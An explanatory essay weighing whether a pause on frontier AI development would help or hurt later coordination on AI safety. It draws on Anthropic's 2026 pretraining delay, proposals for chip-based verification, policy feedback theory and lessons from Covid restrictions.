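# Whether Pausing Frontier AI Development Helps or Hurts Later Coordination on AI Safety

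## What a pause is and which later coordination is at stake

A pause on frontier AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to a specified part of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which models count as frontier changes over time. In 2023 the standard was OpenAI's GPT-4, which its successors have long since passed. Supporters of a pause mostly say it would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. A pause could also affect later coordination. Companies or states that have paused once may find it easier to do so again, because they will know it can be done and will already have some of the tools. But the pause may also end without achieving anything, and the people who called for it may find that nobody listens the next time.

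### How companies build frontier models, and why none wants to stop first

Companies build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from an enormous dataset by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pretraining takes the most time and money and gives the model its basic abilities (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). It also needs huge numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres, which is why many proposals define a pause by computing power. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a human or automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company then tests the model, often uses it internally for a while, and releases it. Internal use matters more than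 it once did because AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI says that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If models came to do all of this work, with each generation building a more capable one, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies may therefore each refuse to go first, even if they all believe a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI's safety framework reflects a similar concern. Rodriguez notes that the company revised it in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Automated research would put a company that pauses even further behind. Today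 it loses roughly a month of lead for each month it pauses, but a rival whose models did all the research, in thousands of copies and around the clock, might gain several months on it in the same time. Countries face similar pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

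### Kinds of pause

People have used the word "pause" for proposals that have little in common. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, according to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten essay summarising the debate. David Manheim, who took part, thought afterwards that many opponents had argued against something other than what the supporters meant. A proposal can avoid most of this confusion by stating who pauses, what stops and how the pause ends.

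The smallest kind of pause is unilateral, when one company or country stops while its rivals carry on. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began one in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had delayed pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). In a coordinated pause, several rivals stop together. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for one in 2023 in an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. A state can also impose a pause by law on every company under its jurisdiction, so that none of them has to stop first, though countries still face that problem with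 each other. The participants in West's debate agreed at least to some extent that a successful pause would need governments to act together. Those governments would ban models above a certain size, such as any trained with more computing power than GPT-4, track high-performance chips, and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause.

The effect of a pause depends as much on which activities stop as on which companies stop. A halt to pretraining delays the next generation of models but lets a company keep improving its current one. A halt to reinforcement learning also prevents much of that improvement. A company can also keep a finished model out of its own research for a time. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Withholding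 a release keeps a model from the public, but hackers could still steal it. Rodriguez sees this weakness in any rule that takes effect only after a company has built something dangerous. She also corrects a common misunderstanding by noting that people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do now if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow.

If a pause stops only one stage of development, the other stages can continue, and some of the effort will move to them. According to UA.News, Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it.

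A pause can end on a date, on a condition, or at no stated point. A date is easy to announce and check, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. A condition ties the length of the pause to the problem. Under the "checkpoints" that Rodriguez discusses, a company whose model reached a dangerous level of capability would have to stop making it more powerful until the company could show that the model was under control. It is hard to know what evidence to accept. If no end is stated, the decision to resume becomes a new political fight. A pause that began with a stated end can also drift into having none, a worry Matthew Barnett raised in the 2023 debate.

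The table compares four versions of a pause from *Pause For Thought* with Anthropic's delay. A "surgical" pause starts just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and lasts no longer than the pausing developers' lead over less careful rivals allows.

| Pause | Who pauses | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause (the 2023 open letter) | AI companies, on request | Training of the largest models | After six months |
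| Surgical pause | The leading company alone, or several companies or states | Development on the verge of dangerous AI | Before rivals catch up |
| Regulatory pause | States | New frontier models | When a regulator is ready to vet them |
| Total stop | States, ideally all of them | Frontier development altogether | No stated end |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | One company | Pretraining of its next model | In January, or later if security still falls short |

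Pacing, unlike a pause, slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Rodriguez describes a clear example, a "speed limit" under which governments cap the computing power that a company may use to train any single model and then raise the cap slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Agreeing to this did not require any of them to stop work.

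In practice people blur pausing and pacing. Amodei announced his company's delay in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", and a six-week halt to one stage does slow the company as a whole. The halt is still a pause in the sense that matters here, because a named activity stops completely and later restarts. Outsiders can see both moments, ask what the company did in between, and cite the answer for years. A speed limit that rises a little every few months gives them much less to cite, so people have stronger hopes that a pause will set a useful precedent, and stronger fears that it will set an embarrassing one, than they do about pacing.

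### The question

Later coordination means any future joint restraint on AI among companies or states. Its possible forms vary widely in strength. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on safety practices that six US companies have already signed, and a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Amodei wants a federal law because he thinks only a law can make compliance widespread. A second pause would also count if it were coordinated, though even a pause by one company alone might help persuade the others to join.

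For a pause with specified participants, scope and ending, let *p*₁ be the chance of effective later coordination if that pause happens now, and *p*₀ the chance if no pause happens now. The precedent effect is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the question is whether it is positive or negative, and how large. It may differ between kinds of pause. For example, a treaty among states could raise the chance of further agreements, while a lone company's pause that its rivals exploited could lower it.

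The word "effective" excludes agreements that change nothing. Coordination is effective if it covers the developers who matter, lets them check on one another, and comes before the danger it is meant to prevent. A pause followed only by declarations that nobody enforces has not raised *p*₁.

The right comparison is with what would have happened without a pause, not with the world the day before the pause began. Without a pause, capabilities keep growing, accidents may happen, and governments may become more or less willing to act. A treaty signed two years after a pause might have been signed anyway. Simply counting how often those who paused later cooperated also doesn't show whether pausing helped, because companies and governments willing to pause were probably more cooperative to begin with.

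A pause could make later coordination easier without itself reducing risk. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will ever become "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. He expects the real danger to come from better algorithms of some other kind. He also guesses that scaling and algorithmic progress compete for effort, so stopping very large training runs would push researchers towards new algorithms and bring the danger closer. Suppose he is right and governments impose such a stop anyway. They count chips, inspect data centres and get used to trusting each other's inspectors. The pause has failed to reduce risk and may have increased it, but the next agreement, perhaps one aimed at the right target, can begin with a working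 inspection system.

A pause can also lower risk without teaching anyone else how to pause. For example, a company might discover a serious flaw in a half-trained model, stop training, fix the flaw and resume without telling anyone.

A full assessment of a pause would add the two effects together. If *D* is the amount by which the pause directly reduces the risk of catastrophe, and *V* the amount by which effective later coordination would reduce it, the total reduction is roughly

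*D* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*,

assuming that the coordination would be worth about the same with or without an earlier pause. To take invented numbers, suppose that coordination would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that a pause raises the chance of coordination from 30% to 40%. The second term is then worth one percentage point. If the pause lowers that chance to 20% instead, the same point is lost, and a pause with a small direct benefit could do harm overall.

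### Where the question came from

Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* on LessWrong on 27 April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter. He wrote that a halt to unprecedentedly large training runs was probably good if transformative AI would come from language models or something close to them, and probably counterproductive if it would come from something less like them. Most of the post is about other things, chiefly the mistake of thinking that AI must be safe if language models stop short of transformative AI. In June 2026 Byrnes added that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", since language models might keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

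The argument about later coordination arose in the comments. In *All of watermark's Comments + Replies*, the reader watermark objected that better language models would speed up all research, including research into whatever came after them, so pausing them might still help. Byrnes replied with considerations on both sides, mostly about algorithmic progress. A pause might slow that progress by leaving researchers with worse coding assistants and companies with less profit to reinvest, or might speed it up by making the cutting edge cheaper to reach, so that more groups competed on algorithms alone. Byrnes also listed an argument that a pause would make the next one easier, because it was "practice for later" and "policy wins beget policy wins", and an argument that it would make the next one harder, because people would learn to see an AI pause as an "overreaction to a big nothing".

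Both sides of the question therefore come from one comment by Byrnes, who did not say which of the two effects he expected to be larger. Overall, he thought, without much confidence, that a pause on scaling would probably lead to more algorithmic progress. watermark called the "crying wolf" argument a dangerous way to think about coordinating on AI safety, and thought that the points in favour of a pause outweighed the reputational risk "by a lot". Byrnes replied that it was "incredibly stupid" to blame people for preparing too much when the preparation was sensible given what they knew, but that people do it, and that anyone planning a pause should keep that in mind. watermark then granted that a pause could damage reputations if it produced no interesting alignment research, though they did not expect that outcome, and suggested making the pause's purpose clear and defining what would count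 as success.

This is very weak evidence. Two people exchanged intuitions in a comment thread when no frontier company had tried anything of the kind.

As of December 2026, outsiders have an actual pause to judge while the terms of joint restraint are still undecided. Anthropic is due to resume pretraining in January unless Amodei extends the delay, and Gangwar reports that the company wants other AI developers to follow its example. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

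## How a first pause could make later ones easier

Byrnes summed up the hopeful view in two phrases, "practice for later" and "policy wins beget policy wins". Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, made a fuller case in a short 2026 post, "AI pause: the case for ASAP". She was replying to people who want a pause eventually but not yet. Some of them expect more capable models to help with safety research, some want to save a limited stock of "pausing credit", and some fear a backlash if a pause comes and no danger appears. Grace found these reasons questionable and offered contrary claims she considered at least as likely, including that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again.

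She briefly gave several reasons. She said that many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and that the machinery built for one pause would be reusable for the next. She also argued that doing something once usually makes it much easier to do again, and that nobody should try the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. She thinks the public hates AI but feels powerless over it, and would become more active after seeing institutions change a technology's course.

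In a separate forum discussion, a commenter questioned the assumption that there can be only one pause, arguing that a first pause would leave infrastructure and a precedent for later ones. It could also make a second pause more useful if developers spent the first making AI models better at philosophy and long-range strategy, since these skills may otherwise lag behind the models' maths and coding. The other participant agreed that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but thought it might also make one less likely if people saw nothing concretely useful come out of it.

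Neither argument is backed by data, and both combine claims that can be true or false separately. For example, a pause's popularity doesn't determine whether it leaves behind anything useful, such as a good inspectorate.

### Machinery

Whoever enforces a pause needs to know where the AI chips are, have the legal power to stop certain uses of them, and be able to tell whether those uses have stopped. If a first pause puts all this in place and it remains after the pause ends, a second pause can start sooner and with less argument about whether anyone will cheat.

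*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what governments would need in order to keep the option of restraining AI if they come to think further development is too dangerous. They would prohibit training runs above a threshold of computing power and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices on the hardware would check that the chips were not training forbidden models. Officials would track new chips from the factory to those data centres and restrict research that could undermine the scheme, such as ways to spread a training run over many small sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes relying more on people. Inspectors from the US and China would get physical access to frontier companies and could read, but not change, their internal messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors would use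 monitoring systems that the companies already run.

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would build limits on AI training into the chips themselves. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Training a model requires certain operations that running a finished one does not, and a chip designer can restrict a chip's ability to perform them. Such a chip would run existing models efficiently to answer users' questions, but it would be of no practical use to a person or another AI trying to build a successor model.

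Under the plan, governments would first halt production of chips that can train frontier models, including the Nvidia chips that fill today's largest data centres. Factories would make inference-only chips instead. Meanwhile, governments would find and register nearly all existing training-capable chips and monitor their use. As the new chips arrived, data centres would retire the old ones. The pause on training could last about ten years, and people could keep using approved models throughout.

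The plan is plausible because so few firms can make advanced chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that ASML depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier chips need, while three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. It concludes that halting all production is feasible and that nobody today could build a secret factory for such chips.

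Cheating would also require a lot of hardware. By Fithian's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, or at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months. A hidden cluster of 10,000 similar chips would need 40 to 60 months for the same work, even if its smaller size did not make it less efficient. If better algorithms cut the work to a quarter, the time would fall to 10 to 15 months. The plan therefore makes the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

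Hardware of this kind would outlast the pause. A world that had spent ten years making inference-only chips would have few training-capable ones left, and its factories would need time to switch back, so a second pause soon afterwards would have much less training to stop. The register of chips would also survive if someone kept it up to date.

Some of this machinery would lose value over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during such a pause even if both sides comply, so a secret programme would need less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and checks that were fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the fifth. The hardwired plan would partly address this, because the new chips could not be used for training, but it has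 no comparable safeguard against better algorithms. Monitoring also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that it cannot rule out algorithmic research in secret data centres, or training there that uses the results. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* doubts that the chokepoints will hold, since the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. Those chips are well short of the frontier, and Fithian thinks China has not come close to a fully domestic supply chain. Even so, a ten-year plan has to allow for continued efforts to get around it throughout that period.

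The most important objection to the precedent effect is that governments could build much of what later pauses would need without pausing first. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US to develop verification technology and government expertise now, though they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making companies disclose how they divide their computing power, having independent auditors check the figures, and then capping the share that goes into making models more capable. This would slow development without pausing it, and would still produce auditors and records. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, during which governments could set up something more durable.

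If this work goes ahead anyway, it doesn't count as a benefit of a pause, because the tools exist in both of the scenarios that *p*₁ and *p*₀ compare. A pause would add urgency and test the tools in practice, and governments do sometimes fund in a crisis what they neglected for years. But how much a pause helps later ones in this way depends on the tools it requires. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests, as a stopgap, a temporary pause that governments could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The AI Futures Project chose this design partly because it is simple, and a simple pause leaves fewer tools for later pauses to use.

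### Proof that it can happen

Grace's point about impossibility has some support from Dario Amodei, who began the most prominent pause so far. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as still believing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". One commenter under Grace's post called a pause a fairy tale, arguing that labs will not stop researching and that capital runs America. If many influential people think this way, a successful pause could change their minds faster than any written argument.

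A successful first pause would change sceptics' minds only about feasibility. Amodei objected to a pause on grounds of both feasibility and desirability, and someone who thinks a pause is undesirable has no reason to want another just because the first was possible. The first pause also has to demonstrate what sceptics doubt. If a company stops one stage of its own work for six weeks, it shows that a company can do that and stay in business, which most sceptics already believed. They doubt that the US and China could stop together while each suspects the other of cheating, and one company's pause provides almost no evidence about that.

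In June 2026, before Grace's readers debated her post, the US Commerce Department forced a halt on Anthropic, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. One commenter took this as evidence that Washington could shut down domestic development quickly after a frightening incident, and another said it had shifted their view somewhat. A third objected that stopping public release while development continues is in many ways worse than useless. The episode showed that officials could act fast against a company within their reach. A pause on development requires more than that, but supporters of a later domestic pause would have less to prove.

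Grace's claim about the public goes further than the polling, which does not show that Americans feel powerless or that seeing a pause would make them more active. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. One commenter also doubted that people hate AI at all, given how long AI apps have topped the app-store charts.

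An attempt to pause can also fail publicly. If companies announced a joint pause and one of them broke it within a month, people who had called the idea impossible would have an example to cite. How useful an attempt is likely to be as a demonstration therefore depends on its odds of success, and a pause that even its supporters think is unlikely to hold is a poor candidate.

### Practice

Fithian says the tools for verifying a pause are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable. This is a good reason to use them before anyone's safety depends on them. A first pause would show which chips the register had missed, how often the monitors raised false alarms, and whether a company could move banned work into a permitted category. Its organisers could fix those faults while the models were still relatively safe. Lifland applies this argument on a smaller scale to Anthropic's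 14-day waiting period, which he likes partly because it lets a company practise the technique.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, 2026) gives reasons to practice pausing early. AI that could do most jobs as well as skilled people would be worth so much that companies and their lobbyists would fight hard to keep developing it. It would also speed up AI research, perhaps until one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, which officials would find much harder to detect. Society might also change so much that earlier plans no longer fit. Dickens concedes that anger over job losses might outweigh these obstacles, and hopes it would.

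These reasons also limit how much inspectors could learn from a first pause, because a later one would be a different task. With today's models, *The Closing Window* would let inference continue freely. Once catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, even on small clusters. Inference needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, so an inspectorate that had learned to spot training runs on 100,000 chips would have little practice at this. But it would keep its legal powers and its working relations with foreign counterparts, which may take the longest to build.

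Companies would also learn from a first pause where the rules were loose, and a state that meant to cheat would learn how the inspectors worked. In the discussion of Grace's post, the commenter who raised Covid disliked calling any real pause a "trial run", because nobody can control the conditions of a national policy as they can in a trial. If capabilities grew more slowly in the year after a pause, it would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown the pause had caused.

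### Policies that make their own politics

Political scientists have studied a more general version of "policy wins beget policy wins" for decades as policy feedback. In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), Theda Skocpol traced how laws shape politics, as well as the more familiar path from interests and elections to laws. A policy changes what the state can do by giving it officials, records and experience. It also changes groups in society, including what they want and how well they can organise to get it. Both changes then affect the next policy.

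Paul Pierson's "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993) sets out the mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, so they organise to protect what they have gained. Citizens and officials also learn from policies what government can do and whom it serves. Once people have bought houses, chosen careers or built factories on the assumption that a policy will continue, ending it becomes expensive. In the standard example, American Social Security gave older people a steady income and a shared reason to vote, and they became its most reliable defenders.

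Feedback can also work against the policy that started it, which Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver call self-undermining feedback. In Skocpol's own main case, the US paid pensions to Union veterans after the Civil War so generously that by 1910 they reached more than a quarter of elderly American men. Politicians had used the pensions to reward supporters, so many reformers came to associate public pensions with corruption and were wary of copying the old-age pensions that other countries were introducing for workers. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded older people's health cover and charged the better-off among them for it, although many already had similar cover. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

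So under this theory, whether one policy win leads to another depends on who gains from a pause, who loses, and which of them can organise. Much of the gain would be a lower chance of catastrophe, spread over everyone alive, and people rarely organise to defend a policy because it may have prevented a disaster. The losses would fall on AI developers, their investors and the makers of training chips, who are few, rich and well informed about what they have lost.

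A pause could create organised supporters. Auditors, inspectors and their equipment suppliers would have jobs and contracts to protect. The hardwired plan would create an industry making inference-only chips, including chips with one approved model fixed in the circuits. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models quickly replace old ones, and a long pause would make them a better investment, as three of the plan's authors note in Mint. Their makers would then want the pause to continue. When it ended, they might lobby for another, or they might have lost so much money on the first that they would never trust such a policy again.

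Supporters of this kind also create problems. The same three warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, which would give the public a reason to resent the pause and would partly repeat the pension story. A commenter on Grace's post, citing nuclear power, argued that a regulator whose only job is to prevent harm has no incentive to let a technology proceed. Policy feedback theory makes this fear reasonable. Even if the regulator behaved well, the fear itself would hurt later coordination, because companies that expect any pause to become permanent will fight the next one from the first day.

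### A signal to rivals

Lastly, a first pause could influence other countries. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Holliday makes the weaker claim in Nautilus that a temporary unilateral American pause might encourage China to take an interest. The ten-year plan itself assumes that both countries take part, and that each wants to pause only if it can verify that the other has.

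Talk is a poor guide to intentions because an insincere government can say the same things as a sincere one. A costly act can do better, if the cost would put off a bluffer. Suppose that a pause costs the US an amount *c*. A serious government, which wants mutual restraint because it fears the technology, values a cooperative Chinese response at *B*ₛ. A bluffing government, which hopes only that China will slow down while America prepares to sprint, values it at *B*_b. The pause separates the two when

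*B*_b < *c* < *B*ₛ.

A pause can show that a government is serious only if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing government would refuse but a serious one would accept. Lost months of training suit this purpose because nobody can get them back.

A month's pause by all the leading US companies might shorten their lead over China by less than a month, because Chinese developers rely partly on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from papers and gossip. If American labs slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of that help. Restrictions on American companies would therefore take away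 a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it.

This makes a unilateral pause safer for the US but less convincing as a signal that it is willing to reach an agreement. A Chinese official who accepted those estimates could conclude that Washington had given up very little. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate alone, without necessarily needing an agreement, which undercuts the message such a pause is meant to send.

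China would also have to believe that the pause was real. Without inspections, it would see only an announcement and a gap between product releases, and a company can produce both while training in private. China would then have to read the motive correctly. A company that stops because its model weights are easy to steal is fixing a problem it would have had to fix anyway, so a rival learns little about whether the company wants to cooperate. The pause would be stronger evidence that the US wanted to cooperate if the US tied it to a specific offer, with a deadline for China to respond and terms for inspecting both sides.

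Another danger is that a rival sees the pause as an opportunity. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader whose rival keeps racing. In the model, domestic rules such as a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay before using new models in research reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world as a whole. This result is from one calibration of one model, and it concerns pacing rules more than a short pause. Still, it shows that restraint a rival doesn't match can do harm beyond the leader's lost revenue. A leader that had been through this would probably be slower to offer restraint again.

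### The Covid comparison

All five mechanisms depend in some way on Grace's premise that doing something once makes it easier to do again. The first serious objection under her post came from a commenter who, given the politics of Covid restrictions, was not sure that the world is as prepared for a pandemic now as it was in 2020. Before the pandemic, most people presumably agreed in the abstract that such restrictions could be necessary. Afterwards there was less agreement, and opponents had had years to organise. Covid restrictions are less like an AI pause than moratoria on recombinant DNA experiments or nuclear tests are, but they were recent, familiar and enormous, and researchers have measured some of what followed.

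Evidence from the United States supports the commenter's point about law. In September 2021, Lauren Weber and Anna Maria Barry-Jester reported for Kaiser Health News that at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public-health powers. Legislators in at least 16 had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. In those states, an official facing the next outbreak has fewer legal powers than in January 2020, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the machinery argument.

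Trust fell as well. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, and recovered only to 76% a year later. Roy Perlis and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* (2024), found a steeper fall in the share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals, from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. These figures don't show how much of the fall came from the restrictions. A disease that killed more than a million Americans, a bitter election and many false claims came at the same time, and trust was probably unusually high in April 2020.

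Covid vaccines show that learning and backlash can occur together. Another commenter on Grace's post offered Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine development and production in advance, as a model that could only help next time. Regulators did authorise the first vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers now know how to make hundreds of millions of doses of messenger-RNA vaccines. But Americans also became less willing to use vaccines. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 messenger-RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Measles vaccination among kindergarten children, which was not part of the Covid programme, fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

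South Korea's experience with MERS, a more deadly coronavirus, made its response to Covid easier. A 2015 outbreak of MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the public blamed the government for reacting slowly and hiding which hospitals had cases. Legislators then gave health officials stronger powers to trace contacts, and regulators created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. Regulators used that route in February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first confirmed Covid case. In the United States, experience with Covid made the next response harder. The difference seems to be mainly that Koreans concluded their government had done too little about MERS, while many American legislators concluded theirs had done too much about Covid.

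The effect of such a judgement is easy to see in a simple model. Let *w* be the chance that governments are willing to pause when a pause is needed, and *m* the chance that they can carry one out if willing. The chance of effective later coordination is then about *w* × *m*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without an early pause *w* is 40% and *m* is 50%, which gives 20%. An early pause raises *m* to 80% by leaving inspectors and registers behind, but annoys so many people that *w* falls to 20%. The result is 16%, so the precedent effect is negative even though governments are much better able to carry out a pause. With *m* at 80%, the effect would be positive only if *w* stayed above 25%.

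One reply to the Covid objection was that an AI pause would disturb almost nobody. Lockdowns closed schools and kept families apart, whereas most people would notice a training pause only in the news. This makes a mass backlash like the one over Covid less likely, but there would still be organised groups that lose from a pause. Another reply was that the next pause would face more dangerous AI, so people would respond as they would to a virus that was visibly worse than Covid. That could well be true, but the greater danger would make people more willing to pause whether or not anyone had paused before, so that increase doesn't count towards the precedent effect.

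### Conditions for a useful precedent

The commenter who raised Covid also suggested that whether doing something once makes it easier to repeat depends on whether people agree, at the time and afterwards, that the measure was good, effective and fair, and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The commenter added that it helps if people roughly understand what worked and what did not. The evidence from Covid and MERS fits this rule well, except that people do not have to think the first attempt went well. Koreans thought their MERS response had gone badly, but they agreed that it had been necessary and that the remedy was more capacity.

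To make later pauses easier, a first AI pause has to be seen as a success by people who did not ask for it, including legislators, rival companies and foreign governments. Those who campaigned for it will call it a success in any case. Its fairness will probably depend on exemptions. If companies stop training while an intelligence agency continues, or if a few incumbents collect monopoly profits from approved models, those who lost out will remember that the pause applied only to them. Ending the pause when its organisers promised also seems important, because people who fear a permanent ban have a reason to resist even a short pause.

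Agreeing to a pause would, by itself, increase willingness to pause again but leave no institutions for carrying out a later pause. Those institutions have to keep their staff, budget and legal basis after the first pause ends, and legislators would need to settle this at the start, while they still cared about the issue. For the pause to work as a signal to China, it also has to come with evidence that Chinese officials can check for themselves.

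These conditions conflict. A short pause that requires little sacrifice is the easiest to call fair and the least likely to create determined enemies, but it leaves little machinery, proves only what most people already believed, and a rival learns almost nothing from it. A ten-year hardwired pause would leave much more machinery and prove much more, but it would also create enemies with billions of dollars at stake. The most useful precedent would probably be a pause of some months that several rivals join, with working inspections and a stated end. Starting such a pause would itself require substantial coordination.

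## How a pause with nothing to show could discredit warnings about AI

A first pause makes later ones easier only if people who never asked for it come to think it was worth doing. Most of them will judge by what they can see, which may be very little. Suppose the leading companies stop training for six months. Existing models go on answering questions, nobody announces a discovery, and in the seventh month training starts again. This is the "big nothing" that Byrnes had in mind. Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

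1. Supporters justify the pause in public by pointing to danger.
2. The pause ends without a disaster, or a discovery, that would explain to the public why it happened.
3. The public takes this as proof that the warnings were wrong.
4. When the same people warn again, about more dangerous systems, fewer listen.

Supporters of a pause will almost certainly have to talk about danger, because no government stops a major industry without giving a reason. They can choose whether to warn that current models may cause a disaster this year or to argue that people need time to prepare for later models. Six quiet months would count more heavily against the first claim than the second. What the public sees during a pause depends on what researchers find and how much of it they can publish. Concluding from a quiet pause that the warnings were wrong may or may not be justified. Whether people stop listening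 after an apparent false alarm is an empirical question, which researchers have studied for tornadoes and other hazards.

The people in Grace's post who fear a backlash expect it to be worse if the pause has "major economic consequences". So the large sacrifice that makes a pause a convincing signal to a foreign rival would also make voters at home expect more in return.

People who warn about AI can also lose credibility without a pause. They may call for one and fail to get it, and companies may then build the next model without causing a catastrophe. That should be stronger evidence against their warnings than an uneventful pause would be, since the companies built the very thing they warned about. But few people stay angry about a warning that was ignored, because it took nothing from them, whereas a pause imposes large losses on some people. The extra damage from an uneventful pause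 therefore probably comes more from resentment than from what anyone has learned about AI.

### Blame for preparing too much

Byrnes argued that people blame those who overprepare. He linked to an article as an example and asked what politician would want a similar one written about them.

In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On the advice of David Sencer, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country, and it reached more than 40 million people before the end of the year. The pandemic never came, but a small number of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the campaign in December, and Sencer lost his job within months. The side effects explain part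 of the anger, so he wasn't punished only for being cautious, but few people would have judged the side effects so harshly in the middle of a pandemic.

A little arithmetic shows why an official might avoid a pause that she believes in. Suppose she thinks that disaster has a probability *q* without a pause, and that a pause would prevent it. If she pauses, nothing happens in either case, and critics blame her by an amount *a* for the lost growth. If she does not pause, she escapes blame unless the disaster comes, when she receives a much larger amount *b*. She minimises her expected blame by pausing only if

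*a* < *q* × *b*.

With *q* at 10%, an official who wants to avoid blame has reason to pause only if blame for the disaster would be more than ten times as bad for her as blame for a pointless pause. If there is an even chance that the disaster would come after she has left office, it has to be more than twenty times as bad. An AI catastrophe could do many thousands of times as much harm as a pause, but penalties such as losing her job don't grow in proportion to the harm. If the catastrophe killed everyone, she would face no blame at all.

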